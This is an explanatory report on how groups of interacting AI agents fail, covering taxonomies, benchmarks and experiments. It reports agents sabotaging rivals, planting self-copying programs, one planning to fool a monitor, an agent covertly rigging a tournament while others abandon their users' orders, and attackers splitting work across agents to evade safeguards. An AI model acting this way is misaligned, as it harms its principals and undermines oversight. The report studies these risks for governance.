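# Interacting AI agents: how groups of them fail and how the failures can be contained and governed

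## What a multi-agent system is and how it can fail

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. In this report, an AI agent is software that uses a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, do research and respond to customers. They now run agents in groups, and one company's agents increasingly interact with those of another company or a private customer through shared files, markets and websites. Developers have mostly tested agents one at a time, but some failures arise only when agents interact.

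### Agents and principals

An agent is a system that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then repeats. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a dentist's appointment. It plans to look for a slot that suits the person's calendar, opens the clinic's booking page, observes that Tuesday is full, and makes a new plan around Thursday. The language model does the planning. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns its text into clicks and commands and feeds the results back as text. A fixed script that sends a document to one model for translation and to another for a summary has no such loop, so it is not an agent on this definition.

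An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both individuals and groups. The patient is the booking agent's principal. If the clinic has its own agent to manage the diary, the clinic is that agent's principal.

Agents can affect one another through any channel, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both write to. People can create a multi-agent system without planning to or knowing it, as when two colleagues' assistants edit the same calendar. Copies of a single model also count as separate agents, because each copy works from its own context, the text it is currently processing.

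### The main arrangements

In a pipeline, each agent finishes its part and hands the work to the next. For example, when a bank customer asks about a lost card, a router agent identifies the topic and passes the question to an agent that handles lost cards. This is the least risky arrangement. In the customer-facing systems Reid and colleagues studied, often only one agent was active at a time and it received the whole original conversation, which left little room for misunderstanding.

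An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job and hands the parts to other agents, its subagents. For example, if a programmer asks for a new feature in a phone app, the orchestrator might give the screen layout to one subagent and the database to another, then combine the results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, as an example of a product that delegates in this way. The orchestrator is the weak point in such a system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that subagents generally do not see the full task, so a bad division of the work affects all the work that follows.

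Peer agents have no orchestrator above them. When a firm hires someone, a personnel agent may register the new employee while an IT agent creates the accounts and a finance agent sets up the pay. Each has a standing job of its own and must get what it needs from the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result, but struggle when the others are long-lived equals with goals of their own.

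In the last arrangement, the agents have different owners. For example, a traveller's assistant asks a hotel's booking agent for a refund, and nobody has authority over both. How much control is possible depends on what rules the owners share, so Reid and colleagues sort systems into three governance tiers: one organisation, an agreed federation of several, and the open internet.

Real systems mix these forms. An orchestrator with ten subagents may also be one peer among several, or may interact with a stranger's agent on a website.

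### Why testing each agent is not enough

The central claim of the field is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", as Reid and colleagues put it in 2025. For example, in 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other, ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Hammond and colleagues describe the episode as amusing and harmless.

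Two simple pricing rules can produce such a spiral. Suppose one seller's bot always prices a book 1% below its rival's price, and the rival's bot always prices it 25% above the first bot's. Each full round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. If the product were below 1, the price would shrink towards zero instead. Both bots follow their instructions exactly, and each instruction is sensible for a shop to give. But whether the price keeps rising depends on the product of both multipliers, so neither seller could predict it by testing only one bot.

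Those bots were far simpler than today's agents and had different owners. Reid and colleagues describe an invented case in which a single retailer owns all the agents and still loses out. A forecasting agent detects a craze for retro games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. The purchasing agent orders a huge number of consoles, assuming current prices, while the pricing agent uses the same forecast to raise prices by 250%. Demand collapses at the new price just as the stock arrives. Each decision would have been reasonable if the other agent had changed nothing.

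This is a familiar kind of bad management, which limits how alarming the example is. A competent retailer would have given purchasing and pricing a common target, or made one wait for the other. Still, either repair is a change to the group, and nobody would have found it by inspecting the purchasing agent more closely. The two Amazon sellers had no common manager to make such a change.

The claim only denies a guarantee, and does not imply that groups are generally worse than single agents. Reid and colleagues note that several agents can correct any one agent's mistakes by voting on an answer or averaging their results. Finding out whether a given group is safer or less safe than its members requires testing the group.

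### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues produced the most developed classification of how multi-agent systems can fail for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. They distinguish three failure modes based on whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and whether the agents' goals are identical, different but overlapping, or completely opposed.

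| What people want | The agents' goals | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | The same | Miscoordination: the agents fail to work together anyway |
| Cooperation | Different but overlapping | Conflict: the agents miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none |
| Competition | Usually different but overlapping | Collusion: the agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

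One combination is missing because when agents' goals are completely opposed, any gain for one is a loss for another, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

Driving offers a simple example of miscoordination, because either side of the road is safe only if everyone uses the same one. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy further on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without the extra training and in 31 of 40 with it. The model is old and the sample small, so the figures are a poor guide to failure rates today. But they show that training each agent to suit its own country can make the pair worse at coordinating.

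"Conflict" here covers war and sabotage, but also any case in which agents with partly different goals miss a possible gain. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. One low-stakes example in the taxonomy is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every diner had such an assistant, restaurants would be fully booked but many of their tables would stay empty.

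In collusion, by contrast, cooperation itself causes the harm. The standard example is shops that keep prices high together, at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues stress that developers need not intend collusion, because an agent that learns from experience may discover that it earns more by not undercutting its rivals.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals. Agents that pursue those goals more skilfully may do more damage.

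Beneath the failure modes lie seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about any of the three:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another needs to know, as the seller of a used car does.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, favour traits that cause trouble among other agents.
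- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops, as the two booksellers' bots did.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss bargains that would have helped both sides.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: a group gives attackers openings that a lone agent would not.

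Sorting failures by agents' goals misses the many failures that happen because agents are unreliable, whatever they are trying to do. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this gap and treat these failures under the risk factors. The 2025 list by Reid and colleagues, which concerns agents inside one organisation, focuses first on unreliability. Five of its six failure modes are mainly failures of competence: errors that cascade from agent to agent, garbled messages, blind spots that agents share because they run on similar models, agents that agree too readily, and agents that misjudge what the others know. Only the sixth, agents with competing targets, is about goals. The Reid list is probably the better guide for a company running its own agents today, while the Hammond taxonomy matters more once agents have different principals.

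In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 published frameworks of AI risk and found that only 7% of them, or about five, covered multi-agent risks.

### Accident, attack and emergent misbehaviour

How a harm begins is separate from the form it takes. Slattery and colleagues classify every risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it and whether it is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. In groups of agents, these distinctions separate three kinds of event that people easily confuse.

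In an accident, no human or AI agent intends the harm. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books the trucks.

In a deliberate attack, a person uses a group of agents to do harm or targets the group itself. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it labels GTG-1002 had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the hackers got past the safeguards by having Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass these to other Claude agents.

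Emergent misbehaviour is harmful conduct by a group that no one instructed and that tests of single agents did not show. In a clear case from an Anthropic experiment, researchers set three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabling each other's accounts and writing scripts to shut down each other's work. The researchers had made the tasks conflict on purpose, but nobody had asked for sabotage, and an agent working alone would have had no rival to sabotage. The best-known case outside an experiment of this kind is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agents coordinated through channels nobody had meant them to use.

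A useful way to tell an accident from emergent misbehaviour is to check whether the agents were competent at their tasks. The forecasting agent failed at its task, whereas the three rewriting agents pursued theirs effectively and did harm in the process. More reliable agents would prevent accidents but might make emergent misbehaviour worse. Accidents are harder to tell from attacks, because a false figure can spread through a group in the same way whether an agent misread it or an attacker planted it.

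### How far such systems are in use

Single agents are now common in large companies. In the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions that it records what respondents report about their employers and is not a count of firms. In a survey by Genpact, a firm that sells AI services, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% described their use as broad and consistent across the business (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*).

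None of these figures covers multi-agent systems, and the best evidence on those is less firm. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely designed them to work together. Programming was the exception, since commercial coding tools routinely start subagents to work in parallel. In August 2026 Anthropic also judged that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy". Agents that weren't designed to work together can still meet. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different employees can already run into each other in shared documents, calendars and code, and that consumers' own agents have begun to use companies' customer services.

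## How agents fail to coordinate and come into conflict

Agents that share an owner and a goal can still fail as a team, for example by repeating each other's work or handing in a result that none of them checked. If their instructions contradict each other, they can come into conflict, as the three Anthropic agents did when rewriting one program. If they share a limited supply, such as a computing budget, individually reasonable requests can add up to more than is available.

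### Failures among agents with the same goal

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, or full logs of what the agents wrote and did on a task, from seven ready-made software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Experts read a sample closely and drew up a list of 14 failure modes in three groups, known as MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). A language model then labelled the full set of traces.

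| Group | Share of all failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

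"Misalignment" here means that agents work at cross purposes, not that any of them has bad goals. In one run, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway, and the login failed. A short message telling the supervisor about the requirement would have solved the problem.

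The percentages only compare failures with one another, so they can't show whether a single agent would have done better. Some of the failures also aren't about interaction. An agent could act against its own reasoning while working alone, and without that failure mode the middle group would account for about 19% of failures. MAST is best read as a list of what goes wrong in software built from several agents, including some failures that would happen even with a single agent.

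### Whether better models would be enough

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models improve. Cemri and colleagues, however, conjecture that better models alone won't remove all 14 failure modes, because even an organisation of highly skilled people can fail if it is badly designed.

Their evidence comes from repairing teams without changing the model. ChatDev is a framework that imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. On one set of programming tasks, it succeeded 25.0% of the time. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%. A separate repair, which let the work loop back until a senior agent confirmed that every review was satisfied, raised it from 25.0% to 40.6%.

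This shows that organisation matters for a given model, but it doesn't test the conjecture, which is about what happens when the model improves and the organisation stays the same. Most of the tasks still failed after either repair, so better organisation was not enough. The models in the study are also now old.

Later work gives the conjecture some support. CooperBench measures how well two coding agents work together on 652 tasks drawn from 12 real code repositories. In its tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both strong models in 2025, succeeded on only 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. The pairs used up to 20% of their budget on messages, which reduced clashes between their changes but not the number of failures. Wrong expectations about what the partner was doing caused 42% of the failures, broken commitments 32%, and poor communication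 26%, so clear messages alone would not prevent most of them.

Agents also struggle to coordinate on longer tasks. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put teams of 3 to 20 agents with different abilities into an online role-playing game, where they had to gather materials and craft objects together over more than 50 rounds. The best of four models completed 52.0% of the tasks. Teams lost track of shared plans and confused their roles. All four models were small or older, so we can infer little from this result about the strongest models of late 2026.

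*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) found a more basic failure in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which often don't ask other agents for help at all. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked in a sealed environment with its own documents and could look up the others in a directory. Whether the lead agent contacted anyone depended mainly on whether the task named the documents that another agent held. In one legal task, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because the report was "not provided". Another agent in its directory had the report, but the lead agent had never contacted it. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before the agents they had contacted could reply, and did so more often in larger teams.

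Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents divided work well when their assignments were very clear or very vague, but did worst in between. With vague assignments, the agents sorted out roles for themselves. With half-specified ones, their attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they already had. Some of their teams also deadlocked when members had different constraints and nobody had the authority to decide. An agent that only summarised the discussion could not break the deadlock.

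Agent teams can also fail to make good use of a member that knows more than the rest. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that this was a bigger problem than identifying the expert. The teams tended to average expert and non-expert opinions, and this tendency grew with team size. However, averaging also made the teams more robust against a member that was trying to mislead them.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems on ten benchmarks with a single agent that had the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and answer format. Five of the six scored between 2.56 and 11.29 percentage points lower than the single agent and cost more to run relative to their performance. The sixth scored too close to the single agent to tell which was better. In an additional test on research questions that require web searches and other tools, a workflow in the style of Claude Code scored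 more than 20 points above the best system that did not use Claude, but the gap may be due to the model as much as to the teamwork.

Whether coordination helps or hurts depends heavily on the kind of task. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a Google Research evaluation of 180 arrangements of agents, in which coordination improved performance by up to 80.9% on tasks that split into parallel parts and reduced it by 39% to 70% on tasks that require sequential reasoning. Ten agents can each search a different archive, but in a long proof every step depends on the ones before it, and each handover between agents can lose information.

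### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic tested both kinds of work in its August 2026 study. For the first, a swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security weaknesses. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266, while agents working independently on assigned sections of code found 21. But the swarm processed about four times as much text (27 million tokens against 6.5 million), and roughly half of its finds were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the same directories, the two groups found about as many weaknesses per token. The swarm's advantage was that its members could choose where to search and could specialise. An agent that missed a weakness did not disrupt the other agents' work.

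Building a large program is different because the parts have to fit together. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each swarm ran for 12 hours and had a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers compared five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5.

They measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged, and code sharing, which is how far an agent worked in files that others had also written. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version. To see how code sharing is scored, suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another, and other agents wrote the rest. Weighting the other agents' share of each file by the fraction of the agent's own lines that are in it gives a score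 of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that shares no files with others scores zero.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but left most of their changes unmerged. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of merged work fell steeply for both models as the swarms grew.

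Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because they kept to their own files, where there was little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five, merged a high share of its work while writing code in files it shared with others.

Staying out of each other's way is a reasonable solution, and human programmers divide up files for the same reason. But it means agents can have a high merge rate without collaborating. Neither measure shows whether the product is good, and every swarm in this experiment produced a bad game, with an interface that was hard to understand and a speed unsuited to human players. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

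Sonnet 5's result counts against the strongest reading of Cemri and colleagues' conjecture, since a new model did better in the same arrangement. But greater general ability doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.8 at finding security weaknesses, yet it showed the same tendency not to share files, so developers may have to train models specifically for teamwork.

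### When instructions are incompatible

The agents in the game experiment shared a goal, but the three agents rewriting one program had different goals. Anthropic designed the rewriting experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. The program, written in Python, was a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent was told to migrate it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and all three had access to the machine it ran on. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model.

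With every model, the agents came to treat one another as saboteurs, and it is easy to see why. An agent installs its version and later finds that something else has replaced it. It hasn't heard of any other assignment, so it has no obvious reason to think that an honest colleague is following different orders. It restores its own version and protects it, perhaps with a program that shuts down any competitor. To the other agents this looks like an attack, which in effect it is, and their countermeasures confirm the first agent's suspicion.

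As the fights escalated, agents went beyond locking one another out and planted harmful programs that copied themselves, sometimes disguising these as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to deceive a rival's monitoring program by making its Rust version report itself as TypeScript, so that the program would leave it alone and the agent could finish the migration.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

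- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refuse to go on.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a resolution, for example by standing down.
- Not settled: the conflict is still going when the four hours run out.

Outcomes differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Among the runs that settled, most of those with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models did so within two hours.

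The 98% figure covers only how runs ended, which makes it less reassuring. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done before the three reached a truce. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often lock out the other agents before resolving a conflict productively. A more capable agent can take drastic action sooner, and on a real company's server it might do some damage before the agents make peace.

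The set-up also made conflict very likely, because the agents had contradictory orders, could shut one another out, and had no human supervisor for four hours. A well-run company would restrict at least one of these conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often coding agents come into conflict in ordinary use, but it shows what current models may do when all three conditions are present.

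### What made truces possible

The runs that ended well turned around when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents had no dedicated channel for negotiation, so they left messages where the others would read them, such as in the notes attached to code changes. They explained what they were trying to do, apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that its own hidden program had been bad behaviour.

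Anthropic suspects that the ability to consider what other agents believe and how they will react matters, as does the ability to judge when to stop and defer to a human. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider other agents' beliefs and reactions, and kept escalating, citing their instructions as justification. Understanding other agents does not guarantee restraint. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that removing its rivals' access could harm "real colleagues", but still treated it as an option, weighing that harm against the prospect of an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

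### When a truce fails the principal

A truce ends the fighting, but the agents' principals may still not get what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament in which they would build the application in each language, measure how well each version performed, and let the best one take over. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen looking for favourable ones. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

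The agents settled a question that belonged to their users, and one of them biased the contest, even though the process looks civilised. At most one of the three migrations could have succeeded anyway, but a user who asked for Go may have had reasons that a speed test wouldn't measure, such as a staff that knows only Go. Two human contractors with contradictory orders would normally stop and call the client. Some of the truces did end with a request for human intervention, which is a much better outcome even though the job remains unfinished.

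The problem could also affect whether agents remain corrigible, meaning willing to let their principal correct, redirect or stop them. An agent that treats a deal with its peers as binding has a second source of authority. If the Go user returned and told the agent to resume, it would have to either break its promise to the other agents or disobey its principal. Anthropic didn't report a case of this kind, but it does warn that giving agents autonomy brings benefits while reducing corrigibility and oversight.

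Common ways of scoring agents can miss such failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a single score for the finished task reflects whether the agents completed it, but not how they behaved along the way. For example, an agent may leave out its principal's price ceiling when it passes part of its work to another agent, and the purchase still goes through. They recommend judging each agent separately, against the interests of its own principal. By that standard, the tournament had one success and two failures, whereas a test of only whether the backend was working would record a success.

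### Sharing a limited resource

Even without contradictory orders, agents can harm one another by each taking too much from a shared supply. Economists usually illustrate this with fishing. Suppose five agents share a lake of 100 fish for two seasons. In the first season, each agent catches either 10 or 20 fish. The remaining fish then double in number, and the agents divide them all equally in the second season. The table gives one agent's total catch.

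| | The other four catch 10 each | The other four catch 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| This agent catches 10 | 30 | 14 |
| This agent catches 20 | 36 | 20 |

If one agent catches 20 and the others 10 each, 40 fish remain and become 80. Each agent then gets 16, so the greedy one ends up with 36. Catching 20 instead of 10 brings an agent 6 more fish whatever the others do, because the ten extra fish caught now mean 20 fewer next season, but the other four agents bear four-fifths of that loss. Yet if all five reason this way, each gets 20 fish instead of the 30 they would have had by holding back.

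Agents have more reason to hold back when they draw on a shared resource repeatedly, because they can watch one another and because a depleted resource does not recover. GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues built in 2024, puts agents in this situation. The resource is a lake of fish, a public pasture or a river that factories pollute, and the arithmetic is the same in each case. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The supply holds up to 100 units, and in each of up to 12 rounds every agent privately chooses how much to take. Whatever remains doubles, up to the limit of 100, and the supply collapses if it falls below 5 units. The agents can discuss their harvests between rounds.

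If each of five agents takes 10 units a round, the supply recovers fully every time and each agent collects 120 units over the 12 rounds. If each takes 12, the supply starts the second round at 80 and the third at 40, which is less than the 60 the agents try to take. They empty it in that round, and each ends up with 32 units, almost three-quarters less than if all had taken 10 a round.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) recounts that only a small fraction of the models Piatti and colleagues tested in a 2024 study sustained the shared resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much. In line with this, a later study found that agents managed the resource better when they had to consider future consequences explicitly. The models in the 2024 study are obsolete, so its failure rate is now mainly of historical interest.

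*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), however, reviews newer experiments and reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would give up nothing by coordinating. A model that reasons well may look ahead and preserve the fish, or it may work out, as in the two-season table, that it gains by taking more.

People often protect shared resources by making rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim so that five agents can do the same. After each catch, they discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for overfishing, move resources from one agent to another, or expel an agent from the group. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five. The agents readily wrote rules that would have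 saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, since most people would be uneasy about agents that voted quickly to sacrifice one another. In the study, researchers could steer how willing the agents were to do so.

Fishing games are stylised, but agents already share resources such as budgets and codebases. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments with simulated users and everyday tasks, including a group food order paid for from common money. The users' wishes conflicted only mildly, and a sensible compromise was possible. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. Agents also overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other users wanted. The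 behaviour varied considerably between models and environments, but the failures were not specific to one developer, since the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

In experiments on scarce resources and markets, Huang and colleagues found that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed to stop agents from acting selfishly when selfish behavior benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. In one experiment, agents competed for a small supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap supply, leaving others with slow or unaffordable service and unfinished jobs. Anthropic's agents behaved similarly when they flooded a shared job queue with requests. Better cooperation is not always the solution, because in a market it can amount to price fixing.

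Changes to the environment seem to work better. In the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did. Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results when agents shared a budget. Both remedies require someone with the authority to impose them. Colleagues in one company can accept a common leader or let one agent serve them all, but two companies negotiating a contract would be unlikely to tell the same agent their private limits.

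## How one agent's error spreads to the rest

Agents that cooperate smoothly can also fail, because each relies on what the others report. In the hypothetical factory case, three agents did their jobs properly but used a figure that a fourth had misread. This kind of failure, which starts in one agent and spreads to others through their interactions, is called a cascade. It can end in false consensus, where most of the agents have adopted the same wrong claim and keep relying on it.

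In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted a model of how infections spread, and planted false claims in teams of agents to see how far the claims would spread.

### A model of spread

The model follows a single false claim, for example that a company has moved its customer data to a new server. Each agent is a point in a network, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads what the first writes. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or depends on it, so code that connects to the wrong server counts even if it never mentions the move. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count.

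For each agent, the model keeps a number s between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent has adopted the claim. Two further numbers determine how s changes from one round of messages to the next:

- β (beta) is the transmission probability, the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- δ (delta) is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in one round, whether by checking a source, correcting itself or forgetting.

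Suppose an agent reads messages from two colleagues who have both adopted the claim, and β is 0.37. The agent has a 0.63 chance of not picking it up from the first colleague and the same chance with the second. It escapes both with probability 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40, so it picks up the claim with probability 0.60. If the colleagues have adopted the claim only with probabilities s₁ and s₂, each transmits it with probability β times that number. The chance f that at least one colleague transmits it is then:

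f = 1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…

The formula has one bracket for each agent that the reader listens to. The agent's own probability in the next round is:

s (next round) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × f

The first part covers an agent that had already adopted the claim and has not recovered, and the second covers an agent that had not adopted it and now does. Averaging s over all the agents gives the coverage, the expected share of the group that has adopted the claim. Xie and colleagues call it false consensus when coverage passes a chosen level and stays above it for a set number of rounds.

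### When a small error grows

Whether a small error grows depends on β, δ and the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. To calculate it, we start every agent with the number 1 and, in each round, replace each agent's number with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads. Over many rounds, the average factor by which the total grows per round approaches the spectral radius.

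In a group of six where everyone reads everyone else, each agent's number grows by a factor of 5 a round, from 1 to 5 to 25, so the spectral radius is 5. In a star where one central agent exchanges messages with four others who never hear from one another, the total quadruples every two rounds, so the radius is 2. In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0. The second agent's number drops to 0 a round later, and eventually they all do, so the radius is 0.

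While few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies their expected number by about 1 − δ + β × radius. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which is the case when:

β × spectral radius > δ

In a hypothetical example that is not from the paper, six agents all read one another. β is 0.37 and δ is 0.025, the values Xie and colleagues estimated for a fully connected group of five. The growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 5, or 2.825. If one agent starts with the false claim, the full equation gives an expected 2.8 adopters after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three. Growth slows as fewer agents are left to persuade, and coverage settles at about 97%.

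The early growth would stop only if β fell below 0.025 ÷ 5, or 0.005. Each agent would then pass on the claim less than once in 200 chances, instead of more than once in three. Better recovery alone would not be enough, because the growth factor would still be 1.85 even if every agent dropped the claim after a single round (a δ of 1). At the original β and δ, removing links would stop the growth only if it left no loops, because any network in which a message can return to its sender has a radius of at least 1, and 0.37 × 1 is still far above 0.025.

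### Why a chain still passes errors on

Xie and colleagues found that errors spread through a one-way chain, even though by this condition they should never grow there, because a chain has no loops. The table gives their estimates for three networks of five agents and the coverage they observed after five rounds.

| Network | Spectral radius | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
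| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

The condition concerns whether an error multiplies by circulating among the agents, but an error can travel down a chain if each agent passes it on just once. If each agent has one chance to pass the error on and does so with probability 0.92, the error reaches the fifth agent 72% of the time (0.92⁴). It reaches the last agent in a chain of ten only 47% of the time, but a typical pipeline has only a few steps. Xie and colleagues describe their threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

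A system that looks like a chain may contain loops that a diagram of its messages leaves out. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASPIAN* that agents also influence one another through shared memory, tools and the programs they run. If the last agent in a pipeline saves notes that the first one reads the next day, an error can return to the start of the pipeline.

### How far to trust the estimates

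The values in the table come from 20 trials per network in which the planted item was a random, meaningless codeword. An agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. This makes infection easy to detect, but it measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they believe a falsehood, since a codeword makes no claim for them to doubt. Once every agent in a trial had repeated the codeword, Xie and colleagues counted them all as infected for the remaining rounds, so the very low recovery rates partly result from this counting rule.

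The curves fit closely, but this is a weak test because each fit adjusted two numbers to match only four points. When Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of experiments with meaningful false claims, predicted and observed coverage typically differed by about 17 percentage points, and β ranged from 0.22 in one framework to 0.985 in another. The worked example is therefore a guide to how the three quantities interact, but it can't forecast what a particular team will do.

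The formula for f also assumes that each colleague gives the reader an independent chance of picking up the claim. With a β of 0.37, hearing the claim from two colleagues instead of one raises the probability from 0.37 to 0.60. But if the second colleague only repeats the first one's sentence, a reader who had a good reason to reject it the first time will probably reject it again, and the true figure stays near 0.37. The formula could also underestimate the probability, because a reader who takes agreement as a sign of truth may find two colleagues more than twice as convincing as one.

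### Planted errors in six frameworks

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. They wrote it into the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They tested teams of three or four agents built with six software frameworks: LangChain, MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL.

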